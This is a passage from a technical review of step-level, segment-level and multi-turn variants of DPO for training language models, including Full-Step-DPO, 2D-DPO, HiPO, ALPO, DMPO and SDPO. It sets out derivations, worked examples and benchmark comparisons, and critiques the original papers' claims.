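| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
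| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. GRPO did better on MATH-500 with every model, and Step-DPO did better on AIME and GPQA with the two larger ones, mostly by margins close to the reported uncertainty. Both did much better than whole-answer DPO. Step-DPO's lead of 6 to 8 points over DPO is far larger than the 0.8 to 1.6 points in Lai and colleagues' study, perhaps because a single label gives less information about a solution when it is several thousand tokens long.

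Both the extra structure, which changes how the model writes, and the step labels contributed to the multi-level model's lead, since the multi-level Llama model averaged 55.3% when Xiong and colleagues trained it with whole-answer DPO. The lead therefore does not show that step labels beat final-answer rewards.

Equal data does not mean equal computation either. One argument in the paper against final-answer rewards is that training must wait for each solution to finish. But rollouts must also finish, and labelling one round of pairs for the multi-level model requires about 192,000 of them (3,000 problems, four steps each, two candidates per step and eight rollouts per candidate). A small model can generate many of these with little computation. However, 10,000 problems is a small number for reinforcement learning, and GRPO might gain more from a larger one.

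Yu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. On MATH-500, PPO with a final-answer reward scored 79.6% and DPO scored 82.4%. On AIME 2024, PPO scored 26.7% and DPO scored 20.0%. Choosing critical steps improved both algorithms, raising PPO to 87.8% and DPO to 86.8% on MATH-500. On that test, where training resumed made more difference than which algorithm was used.

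## Weighting every segment of two complete answers

Some researchers train on pairs of complete answers, as in ordinary DPO, but score every segment of each answer. A segment's score determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Step-DPO, by contrast, trains on only one step of each solution and needs pairs of steps that follow the same prefix.

### Full-Step-DPO: a weight for every step

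*Full-Step-DPO* applies this idea to mathematical solutions by changing the gradient of the DPO loss. Let $q_i$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that a process reward model gives to step $y_i$. The gradient for one pair becomes

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\sum_i \alpha_i^w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^w \mid x, y_{<i}^w) - \sum_i \alpha_i^l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^l \mid x, y_{<i}^l)\Big],$$

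$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma q_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma q_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma q_j}}.$$

High-scoring steps get the most weight in the preferred answer, and low-scoring steps get the most weight in the rejected answer. The parameter γ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights.

Suppose the three sentences of the wrong answer about the pens score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. At γ = 0.5, the value in the paper's main experiments, their weights are 0.286, 0.286 and 0.427. The false sentence gets the largest weight, but the two true ones still get 57% of the total, compared with 67% under equal weighting. The correction is gentle because, with scores between 0 and 1, no step at this γ can weigh more than 1.65 times as much as another in the same answer.

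The weights also sum to 1 in each answer, which may matter more. As γ approaches zero, each weight in an answer of $K$ steps approaches $1/K$, whereas DPO gives every step a weight of 1. The method therefore does not turn into ordinary DPO in this limit, contrary to what the paper says. Each step in a ten-step solution would get a tenth of DPO's update, whatever the scores are.

### Scores from final answers

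Scoring each of the $K$ steps in $M$ solutions with $N$ rollouts per step requires $MNK$ continuations. The researchers avoided generating these by labelling every step in a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned model, and trained a copy of that model to predict the labels.

Many of these labels are wrong for individual steps. "Three goes into twelve four times" is correct but gets a 0 because it appears in the wrong answer about the pens. Similar steps also occur in correct solutions, where they get a 1, and the trained model learns something close to the average. Its score therefore estimates how often solutions succeed from that point, as a rollout count would, rather than whether the step is true.

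In one of the paper's examples, Mike buys speakers and tyres but decides against three CDs at \$4.58 each, and the question is how much he spent on car parts. Three models all calculated that the CDs would have come to \$13.74. This step scored 0.36 and 0.30 in two solutions that called the figure the cost of the CDs he didn't buy, and 0.74 in one that called it the amount he would have spent. The two lower-scoring solutions went on to add the \$13.74 to the bill.

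For each problem, the researchers paired the four highest-scoring correct solutions with the four lowest-scoring wrong ones. These are the resulting scores on MATH:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
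| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO also scored highest on GSM8K with all four models, beating Step-DPO by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

The collapse of DPO on Qwen2 is suspicious, because Lai and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with whole-answer DPO. If DPO's updates were too large in the runs that collapsed, dividing them by the number of steps might have prevented the collapse without any scores. In a test of different values of γ on MetaMath-Mistral-7B, however, accuracy was highest at an intermediate value, which is some evidence that the scores help.

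The scoring model came from Qwen2-7B-SFT, the strongest of the four starting models, and the two weakest models gained the most on MATH. Some of that gain could come from using a stronger model's scores to choose their training pairs.

### What unequal weights do to the optimum

Changing the weights of segments can change the policy that training aims for, as well as its speed. Number the segments of an answer from 1 to $K$, and let $s_k$ be the prefix at which segment $k$ starts, so that $s_1$ is the prompt. Write $\ell_k$ for the segment's log-ratio under the optimal policy and $R_k$ for its partial return. By the soft-value identity, $\beta \ell_k = R_k + V^*(s_{k+1}) - V^*(s_k)$. Multiplying by a weight $w_k$ and adding up the segments gives

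$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \ell_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k \;-\; w_1 V^*(s_1) \;+\; \sum_{k=2}^{K} (w_{k-1} - w_k)\, V^*(s_k).$$

When all the weights are equal, the last sum is zero. Otherwise, soft values from the middle of the answer remain, and they differ between the two answers because the prefixes differ. If $w_1$ also differs between the answers, the prompt's soft value does not cancel either.

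In the tree with first steps A and B, the two correct answers earn the same reward and have the same total, 0.246. If the first step is given a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.5, the totals become 0.218 for the correct answer through A and 0.588 for the one through B. The answer through B would count as better by 0.370 under a loss with these weights, although a labeller who cares only about correctness would choose each half the time. Training would move the policy away from the original optimum until the weighted totals matched the labels.

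It would end at the optimum of a different objective, in which the KL penalty on step $k$ has the coefficient $w_k\beta$ instead of β. In the tree, these coefficients are 0.25 and 0.75, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.845 instead of 0.677. After A, it finishes correctly 93.8% of the time instead of 96.7%. A larger weight makes the early updates to a step larger but keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference at that step, so a developer who raises the weight to change a step more may eventually change it less.

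This reading requires the weight to depend only on the prefix, not on what the model writes next. Weights fixed by position, such as the discount factors that some methods apply to conversation turns, meet that condition, but weights based on a segment's own score do not.

Full-Step-DPO differs slightly because it leaves the factor σ in its gradient unweighted. It weights a step differently depending on whether the answer won or lost, so the scores act as a second reward in addition to the labels. At DPO's original optimum, training would still make high-scoring steps more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If a step's weight were the same for winning and losing answers, the average update there would be zero, provided that the labels followed Bradley–Terry.

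### 2D-DPO: sentences scored on several aspects

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, weight the sentences of general chat answers. GPT-4o scored each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. When five people checked each of 500 samples, the majority accepted between 85% and 99% of the scores, depending on the aspect. A weighted average of the five scores, with correctness counting most, gives each sentence a single weight $w_k$. The basic loss puts these weights inside σ:

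$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_k w_k^w \ell_k^w - \beta \sum_k w_k^l \ell_k^l\Big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_k$ is now the log-ratio of sentence $k$ under the policy in training.

Li and colleagues justify this by deriving the optimal policy for a β that varies between tokens, but their β depends on the chosen token as well as the prefix. Maximising the objective then adds a term to the soft-value identity, equal to the average β at that prefix minus the chosen token's β. These terms do not cancel between the two answers, so the loss does not have the claimed optimum.

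Their final loss goes further and splits the pair into separate comparisons. If the shorter answer has $N$ sentences, it matches the $N$ highest-scoring sentences of the preferred answer with the $N$ lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta w_k^w \ell_k^w - \beta w_k^l \ell_k^l\big)\Big].$$

Li and colleagues describe each comparison as ordinary DPO with β set to zero for all tokens outside the segment. But in the weighted identity, a single segment's log-ratio still includes the soft values at its start and end. Setting β to zero also removes the KL penalty from the other tokens, so maximising the objective would mean picking the best-scoring option there.

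The weights on rejected sentences have another problem. Full-Step-DPO reverses the sign of the scores in rejected answers so that training pushes the worst steps down most, but 2D-DPO does not. In the paper's code, scores from 0 to 4 become weights from 1 to 2, which are then rescaled to average 1. The preferred answer about the pens has two sentences, so the loss selects two from the wrong answer, the false one and a true one. If these score 0 and 4, their weights are 0.67 and 1.33, and training starts by pushing the true sentence down twice as hard as the false one. The paper's discussion of the gradient describes the reverse.

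The method still did slightly better than DPO in practice. The version called 1D-DPO uses only the helpfulness scores:

| Model and test | Before | DPO | 1D-DPO | 2D-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | 25.1 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 25.4 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |

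Arena-Hard is another instruction benchmark judged by a language model, and the AlpacaEval scores adjust for length. The order of the methods is consistent, but the 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about two points either way, so none of the differences between DPO, 1D-DPO and 2D-DPO is clear there. Every method used β = 0.2, which was the best of five values for 2D-DPO on Qwen2. The other four lowered 2D-DPO's Arena-Hard score by 1.1 to 2.9 points, at least as much as its lead over DPO.

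### HiPO: a separate loss for each part

Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, divide a response by function. They took pairs of answers from a mathematics forum and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one as a restatement of the question with added context (the refined query), a plan of the reasoning, and a final answer. Each part has its own DPO-like loss, and so does the whole response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HiPO}} = \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathcal{L}_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_k = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_k^w - \ell_k^l)\big)\big], \qquad k \in \{\text{query, plan, answer, whole}\}.$$

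Without the term for the whole response, this is autoregressive DPO with three parts and adjustable weights. Both make the strong assumption that every part of the preferred response is better than its counterpart. GPT-4.1 was instructed to keep the preferred response better after rewriting, which makes the assumption more plausible, but nobody labelled the parts separately.

To find out which parts matter, Kachroo and colleagues trained on one at a time. They also trained in three stages, emphasising first the query, then the plan, then both. These are the average changes, in percentage points, over five mathematical tests:

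| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | +4.5 | −2.0 |
| Plan only | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Answer only | −6.5 | −2.1 |
| All three stages | +4.2 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The normalising constant cancels only for the query, because the query is the only part whose two versions follow the same text, the prompt. Qwen's results fit this well, with the query most useful and the answer harmful. Llama's do not, and its gain from the plan comes entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with an average change of −0.8 on the other four tests.

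The comparison with DPO is also unfair because HiPO trained on responses rewritten by GPT-4.1, while the DPO baseline used the original answers. Qwen's rise from 76.2% to 90.1% on GSM8K after the three stages could come from the new format and GPT-4.1's explanations as much as from the separate losses. Running ordinary DPO on the rewritten responses would distinguish these effects, but the reported results do not include this test.

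### Segments with different histories

In all three methods, the later segments being compared follow different text. *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of translating speech to fit a video's timing, raises this as an objection to DPO. Each segment's probability depends on the earlier segments of its own answer, so comparing segments at the same position is not "apples-to-apples".

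Comparing only the second lines of two translations mixes the quality of each line with the choice made before it. If a character has addressed a stranger formally in German, the next line should stay formal, but that same line would be a mistake in a translation that began informally.

The objection is more serious for the weighting methods than for ordinary DPO, where it concerns how clearly a label identifies the better segment and does not make the total wrong. In the tree, the log-ratio of a correct finish, multiplied by β, is 0.095 after A and 0.465 after B. The difference of 0.370 comes entirely from the history, and the first steps differ by the same amount in the other direction. These differences cancel in ordinary DPO's total, but not when the segments have unequal weights or a separate σ each.

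Weights also affect any text that the answers share. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that ordinary DPO does not directly train the model on a shared opening, even if the model has low confidence in those tokens. The paper adds a term that raises the probability of such tokens.

Full-Step-DPO also changes the probability of steps that both answers share, but not always in the right direction. Suppose both answers open with the same correct step. The preferred answer has three steps, all scoring 0.9, and the rejected one has two, scoring 0.9 and 0.1. The opening step gets a weight of 0.33 in the preferred answer and 0.40 in the rejected one, so training lowers its probability.

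### Subtitles: many versions of each line

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to DPO in *From Utterance to Vividity* and avoid the problem by comparing segments that follow a shared prefix. They wanted a model to translate film and television subtitles more vividly. Each prompt contains 35 lines, so a label for the whole translation gives little information about any one line.

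Their method, adaptive local preference optimisation (ALPO), works through the lines in order. For each line, the model writes 15 translations after the same prefix, and Qwen3-14B scores their vividness from 0 to 100. The preferred translation $t_i^w$ is a random choice from the top three and becomes part of the prefix for the next line. The rejected translation $t_i^l$ is the third worst, because the very worst would be too easy to tell apart. With $p_i$ for the shared prefix, the loss is

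$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} w_i \log \sigma\Big(\beta_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t_i^w \mid p_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_i^w \mid p_i)} - \beta_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t_i^l \mid p_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_i^l \mid p_i)}\Big)\Big].$$

ALPO also uses weights, but each weight multiplies a whole comparison between two translations that follow the same prefix, so the normalising constants still cancel. The weight is larger for lines with more distinct translations. It is zero for lines, such as "Good morning", that have three or fewer distinct translations or whose translations' scores differ by at most 5. The coefficient $\beta_i$ grows with the score gap between the two translations. During training, some prefixes contain randomly chosen candidates instead of preferred lines, so that the model also learns to continue from weaker translations.

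The exact segment loss would require labels that include each line's effect on later lines, but these labels rate each line only by itself. This omission probably matters less for subtitles than for mathematics, where one bad step can make every later step wrong.

A panel of language models rated the vividness of English-to-Chinese translations at 59.1 out of 100 before ALPO and 76.6 after it. Accuracy also rose, from 86.4 to 90.6. ALPO had the highest vividness score in each of six language pairs, ahead of GPT-5 and the human translations. Human translation specialists saw a smaller difference. They preferred ALPO's English-to-Chinese subtitles to the starting model's for vividness in 38% of comparisons, preferred the starting model's in 21%, and had no clear preference in the rest. ALPO was level with DeepSeek-R1 in overall quality.

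Even with shared prefixes, removing the weights lowered English-to-Chinese vividness by 9.2 points, while fixing $\beta_i$ at 0.5 lowered it by only 1.9. Replacing DPO with SimPO or GRPO on the same candidates gave scores of 74.3 and 77.1, so sampling and selecting the candidates probably mattered more than the choice of loss. Longer training kept raising vividness but made the translations less accurate, with more invented content.

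### The case for complete answers

Comparing segments after a shared prefix requires generating new text at every segment. ALPO generates 525 candidate lines per prompt, which took about an hour and a half per language pair on eight GPUs. This is practical because subtitles are short and a model can score them immediately. Reasoning steps take more computation if their scores come from rollouts. A five-step solution with 15 candidates per step and eight rollouts per candidate would need 600 continuations. Full-Step-DPO instead samples 32 complete solutions per problem and scores their steps without further sampling. 2D-DPO can even use existing pairs of answers if a model can score their sentences.

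Weighting methods also train the model on every step, including those after the first error, which Step-DPO discards. If the model has written "four times two is six", making it less likely to continue with "so the pens cost £6" doesn't necessarily damage sound reasoning, because this mainly affects what the model does after that mistake. But Full-Step-DPO only discourages the bad continuation, whereas training on corrections also provides a better one.

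The most direct evidence for this reply is that Full-Step-DPO outperformed Step-DPO on both MATH and GSM8K with all four models. However, Full-Step-DPO learned from newly sampled solutions that its scoring model had selected, while Step-DPO learned from Lai and colleagues' fixed set of 10,000 pairs. A fairer test would give both methods the same solutions and scoring model, and count the compute used to generate Step-DPO's alternative steps.

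## Turns and stretches of a conversation

In a conversation, the model's steps alternate with replies from a person, a second model, or an environment such as a shopping website that returns a new page after every click. A step is now one turn by the model, $a_t$, and $o_t$ is the reply. The state $s_t$ is the whole history so far, so $s_{t+1}$ adds both the turn and the reply. The model doesn't control the reply, and the same turn can get different replies.

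### Lucky and unlucky replies

When a step leads to only one possible prefix, β times its log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in soft value. In a conversation, the model has to choose its turn before it sees the reply, so the best policy can take account only of the average soft value over replies:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - V^*(s_t).$$

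Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of turn $t$. When we add up the turns of an observed dialogue, the soft values no longer cancel completely, because each turn contributes an average and the next one subtracts the value that actually occurred:

$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

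The last sum measures luck in the replies. It is positive if they were better for the model than expected given its turns, and negative if they were worse.

Suppose the model is haggling over a bicycle, and the seller answers its opening message warmly 70% of the time and coldly 30%. The reference model closes a deal with probability 0.8 after a warm reply and 0.3 after a cold one. These are the success rates after A and B in the earlier tree, so at β = 0.5 the soft values are again 0.905 and 0.535, and their weighted average is 0.794. The soft value is 0.111 above this average after a warm reply and 0.259 below it after a cold one.

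Two dialogues with the same opening can both end in a deal, worth 1, one after the warm reply and the other after the cold one. Under the optimal policy, β times the log-ratio of the closing turn is 0.095 in the first and 0.465 in the second. The totals differ by 0.370, although the rewards are equal. DPO's loss counts that difference as an error. No policy can remove it and still separate deals from failures by exactly 1, because the probabilities after each reply must sum to one.

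When the rewards at stake are small, luck in the outcome moves DPO only slightly away from the optimal policy. Suppose the model makes one of two offers, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and the seller's answer ends the conversation. The seller accepts one offer 80% of the time and the other 30%, and a deal is again worth 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy makes the better offer with probability 0.731. If labellers judge by the outcomes and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO learns to make that offer with probability 0.719.

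When the stakes are larger, DPO trained on judgements of outcomes can favour the wrong offer. Suppose a safe offer is worth 0, and a bold one gains 3 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4, for an average of −2.2. At β = 1 the optimal policy makes the bold offer 10% of the time. Labellers who judge outcomes prefer the bold offer in 0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10), or 57%, of comparisons with the safe one. DPO therefore makes it 57% of the time, because a lost comparison counts only once however bad the outcome was.

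### When the replies are predictable

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the identity with the luck term and point out that this term vanishes if the history determines each reply. They train models that solve mathematical problems by writing code and reading its output, and the same code normally gives the same output. The correct loss for this case, which they call M-DPO, is DPO with the log-ratios summed over the model's own turns. The tool's messages stay in the history but are left out of the sum.

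M-DPO and a related loss for single labelled answers gave clear gains with labels based only on final answers. Gemma-1.1-it-7B trained with M-DPO, for example, solved 83.9% of GSM8K and 51.2% of MATH, 6.4 and 5.1 points more than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Xiong and colleagues say the loss is biased for chats with a person or another model. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and subtracting that estimate as a margin, but leave this for later work.

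Song and colleagues had already used the same sum in 2024 for Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). ETO pairs an expert's successful run with the agent's own failed run at the same task, trains the agent on the pairs, and repeats with new failures. Later papers criticise ETO for lacking a derivation, but the M-DPO result provides one when the replies are predictable.

An exact loss can still be a poor guide to which turn mattered. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) argues that DPO enforces the identity only on the total, when it should hold at every step, and so fails to assign credit to individual steps. The next two methods try to improve on ETO, one by reweighting the turns and the other by choosing which turns to compare.

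### DMPO: constraining visits instead of choices

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO's normalising constant can't cancel over several turns because it depends on the state. They change the objective so that the constant is the same for all states.

Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in the state-action occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$. This is how often policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$ and everything scaled to sum to one. The objective is

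$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

If $d^\pi$ could be any distribution, DPO's closed form would give $d^* = d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}} e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and so a reward of $\beta \log (d^*/d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) + \beta \log Z$ for every turn. The constant $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every turn, but each turn adds another copy of it to the dialogue's total reward. Without discounting, subtracting the total reward of a four-turn dialogue from that of a six-turn dialogue therefore leaves two copies.

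Under the occupancy constraint, a difference in length matters because nothing inside a dialogue cancels $\log Z$. Token-level DPO avoids this problem because its soft values cancel from one step to the next, regardless of the number of steps.

Shi and colleagues therefore compare weighted average rewards instead of totals. They multiply each dialogue's discounted reward by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^T)$, so that each contains one copy of $\beta \log Z$. The labels are now assumed to reflect average reward rather than total reward. With γ close to 1, a success worth 1 averages 0.25 over four turns and 0.10 over ten, so the model predicts a slight preference for the shorter success.

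The history contains every earlier turn, so the probability of reaching it is a product of the probabilities of those turns and replies. The replies' probabilities cancel between policy and reference. What remains of the log occupancy ratio at turn $t$ is $\ell_0 + \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t$. Turn 0 appears in the ratio for every turn and the last turn in only one, so collecting terms gives the loss

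$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\ell_t^w - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\ell_t^l\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

For a four-turn dialogue at γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.467, 0.2 and 0.067. As γ approaches 1, they approach 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As γ approaches 0, all but the first approach 0. Shi and colleagues say that the derivation explains why SimPO's division by length works, but DMPO averages the rewards, not the log-ratios. With γ near 1, the weights for a dialogue of $T$ turns sum to about $(T+1)/2$, so longer dialogues still have larger total weights.

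### An optimum that no policy can reach

The closed form treats visits to different states as if the policy could adjust them independently. In the tree with first steps A and B, only the final step earns a reward. Without discounting, the closed form leaves the relative frequencies of A and B unchanged but multiplies visits to correct endings by 7.389. The endings after A would then occur 6.1 times as often as A itself, which is impossible because each of them requires a separate visit to A.

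Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable for an arbitrary reward, because each new state contains the previous one, and that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general. They call DMPO a good approximation that is exact in many cases. In their own experiments, however, the agent receives its reward at the end of the task, as in the tree.

The loss is more defensible than its derivation. If every dialogue has $T$ turns, the same expansion of the occupancy ratio turns the penalty into a sum of ordinary penalties:

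$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

So DMPO does constrain the policy, with a smaller coefficient at later turns. As with segment weights that depend only on position, soft values now give the true optimum and cancel in the usual way. The loss is exact when replies are predictable and dialogues are equally long. Unequal lengths make it inexact because a turn's weight depends on the dialogue's final length. With random replies, the luck term remains, even though the replies' probabilities cancel from the ratio.

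*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) uses Lagrange multipliers to handle the constraint on state visits properly for infinite discounted runs with deterministic transitions. The multipliers cancel between successive states, much as soft values do. All runs have the same length, so they don't need length normalisation. As run length goes to infinity, DMPO's weights also become $\gamma^t$.

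The expansion also weakens one of the arguments for DMPO. In imitation learning, an occupancy constraint can teach an agent to return to the expert's path after a mistake. Here the mistake stays in the history, so the agent can never reach a state that the expert visited.

### DMPO on shopping, science and household tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three text environments. In WebShop the agent buys products that match a description, in ScienceWorld it carries out elementary science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household chores. The preferred runs came from experts and the rejected ones from the fine-tuned agent. In the "noisy" setting, the rejected runs included repeated actions and meaningless words. These are the average rewards there, where "unseen" tasks differ in kind from the training tasks:

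| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama 2 7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral 7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO leads in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by a point or two. DPO has the largest lead, about six of the 140 seen ALFWorld tasks. The researchers also searched nine values of β and ten of γ, which could account for the small leads.

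Llama 2 trained without the noisy runs scored 0.701 on WebShop with DMPO and 0.698 with ETO. The only large gap was on ScienceWorld's seen tasks, where DMPO scored 0.724 and ETO 0.685. On its unseen tasks, DMPO scored 0.617 and ETO 0.611.

The discount factor γ explains the pattern better than the normalising constant. Small values of γ worked best with noisy runs and larger ones with clean runs. DPO also got worse as the noisy runs became longer, while DMPO's performance stayed fairly steady. If an agent repeats itself at the end of a failed run, the repetition will have little effect on a loss that gives late turns little weight.

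### SDPO: choosing a stretch of dialogue

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) keeps equal weights but trains on only part of each dialogue. It uses SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, such as negotiations, in which two characters have private goals. GPT-4o rates each character's success from 0 to 10 and the relationship between them from −5 to 5.

They begin with an agent fine-tuned on dialogues by GPT-4-turbo and collect the agent's conversations in which its goal score is below 7. In each, GPT-4o picks a turn that was important for the goal and could have been better. The agent and its partner then play out five new versions of the rest of the conversation from the history before that turn. They take the version with the highest goal score, using the relationship score to break ties, and keep it only if it improves on the original in at least one of the two scores.

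GPT-4o next selects the stretch of the new dialogue that made it better than the original, starting at the resampled turn and leaving out parts such as closing pleasantries. A stretch of the same length from the original becomes the rejected segment. The final dataset has 1,019 pairs, and 89% of the segments have length 3. The recorded lengths are odd, which suggests that they include the partner's turns and that most segments contain two turns by the agent.

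ETO resamples from the beginning of the conversation, but Ma and colleagues give a good reason to resample from the faulty turn instead. A new conversation may go better because the partner behaves differently, and the agent then gets credit for the improvement. Starting at the faulty turn reduces this problem because fewer of the partner's replies can change.

But taking the best of five versions brings some of that luck back. If the new turns were no better than the old one and the scores varied only by chance, the best of five would still beat a typical original five times out of six. Here the originals had scored poorly, so the odds would be even higher. Averaging the five scores would give a better estimate of whether the new turns helped.

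### Does the SDPO loss follow from its derivation?

SDPO starts from DMPO's occupancy objective and makes the segments equally long so that the copies of $\log Z$ cancel. For segments of $n$ agent turns that begin at turn $e$, the published loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\big(\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The equal weights do not follow from the occupancy formula. The occupancy ratio at each turn contains the log-ratios of that turn and all earlier ones. The log-ratios from before turn $e$ are the same in both dialogues and cancel. The log-ratio of turn $e$ appears in the occupancy ratios of all $n$ turns in the segment, that of the next turn appears in $n-1$ of them, and that of the last turn appears in one. Substituting the formula into the Bradley–Terry model therefore gives weights of $n, n-1, \dots, 1$. In a segment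 with three agent turns, the first should count three times as much as the last.

Ma and colleagues also say that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the sum of rewards. But the discount in the occupancy measure is the same for the policy and the reference, so it cancels in their ratio, leaving only the discount in the sum.

Equal weights can be derived from soft values without requiring segments of equal length. The derivation does require deterministic replies and a label that reflects the reward within each segment plus the soft value at its end. SDPO's labels come from ratings of complete dialogues, which partly reflect how promising the end of the segment was, but also reflect what happened afterwards.

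### The SOTOPIA results

The table shows goal scores for agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, first when the agent talks to a copy of itself and then when it talks to GPT-4o. The average covers six scores, a goal score and a relationship score with each of three partners. "DPO" here compares only the turn at which the two dialogues first differ.

| Agent | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Average |
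|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |
| GPT-4o | 7.90 | 7.90 | 5.17 |

The methods ranked in nearly the same order with a Mistral model, and SDPO again came first. SDPO averaged 4.44 on SOTOPIA's harder situations, where one-turn DPO (4.23) was slightly ahead of ETO (4.20) and DMPO (4.11). Training on one turn hardly changed how strongly the model favoured the better dialogue at later turns, which helps to explain why longer segments worked better overall.

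Ma and colleagues varied the number of turns on each side:

| Rejected segment | Preferred segment | Goal, self-chat | Relationship, self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 |
| Same as preferred | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed | Training collapsed |
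| All remaining turns | All remaining turns | 8.19 | 3.34 |

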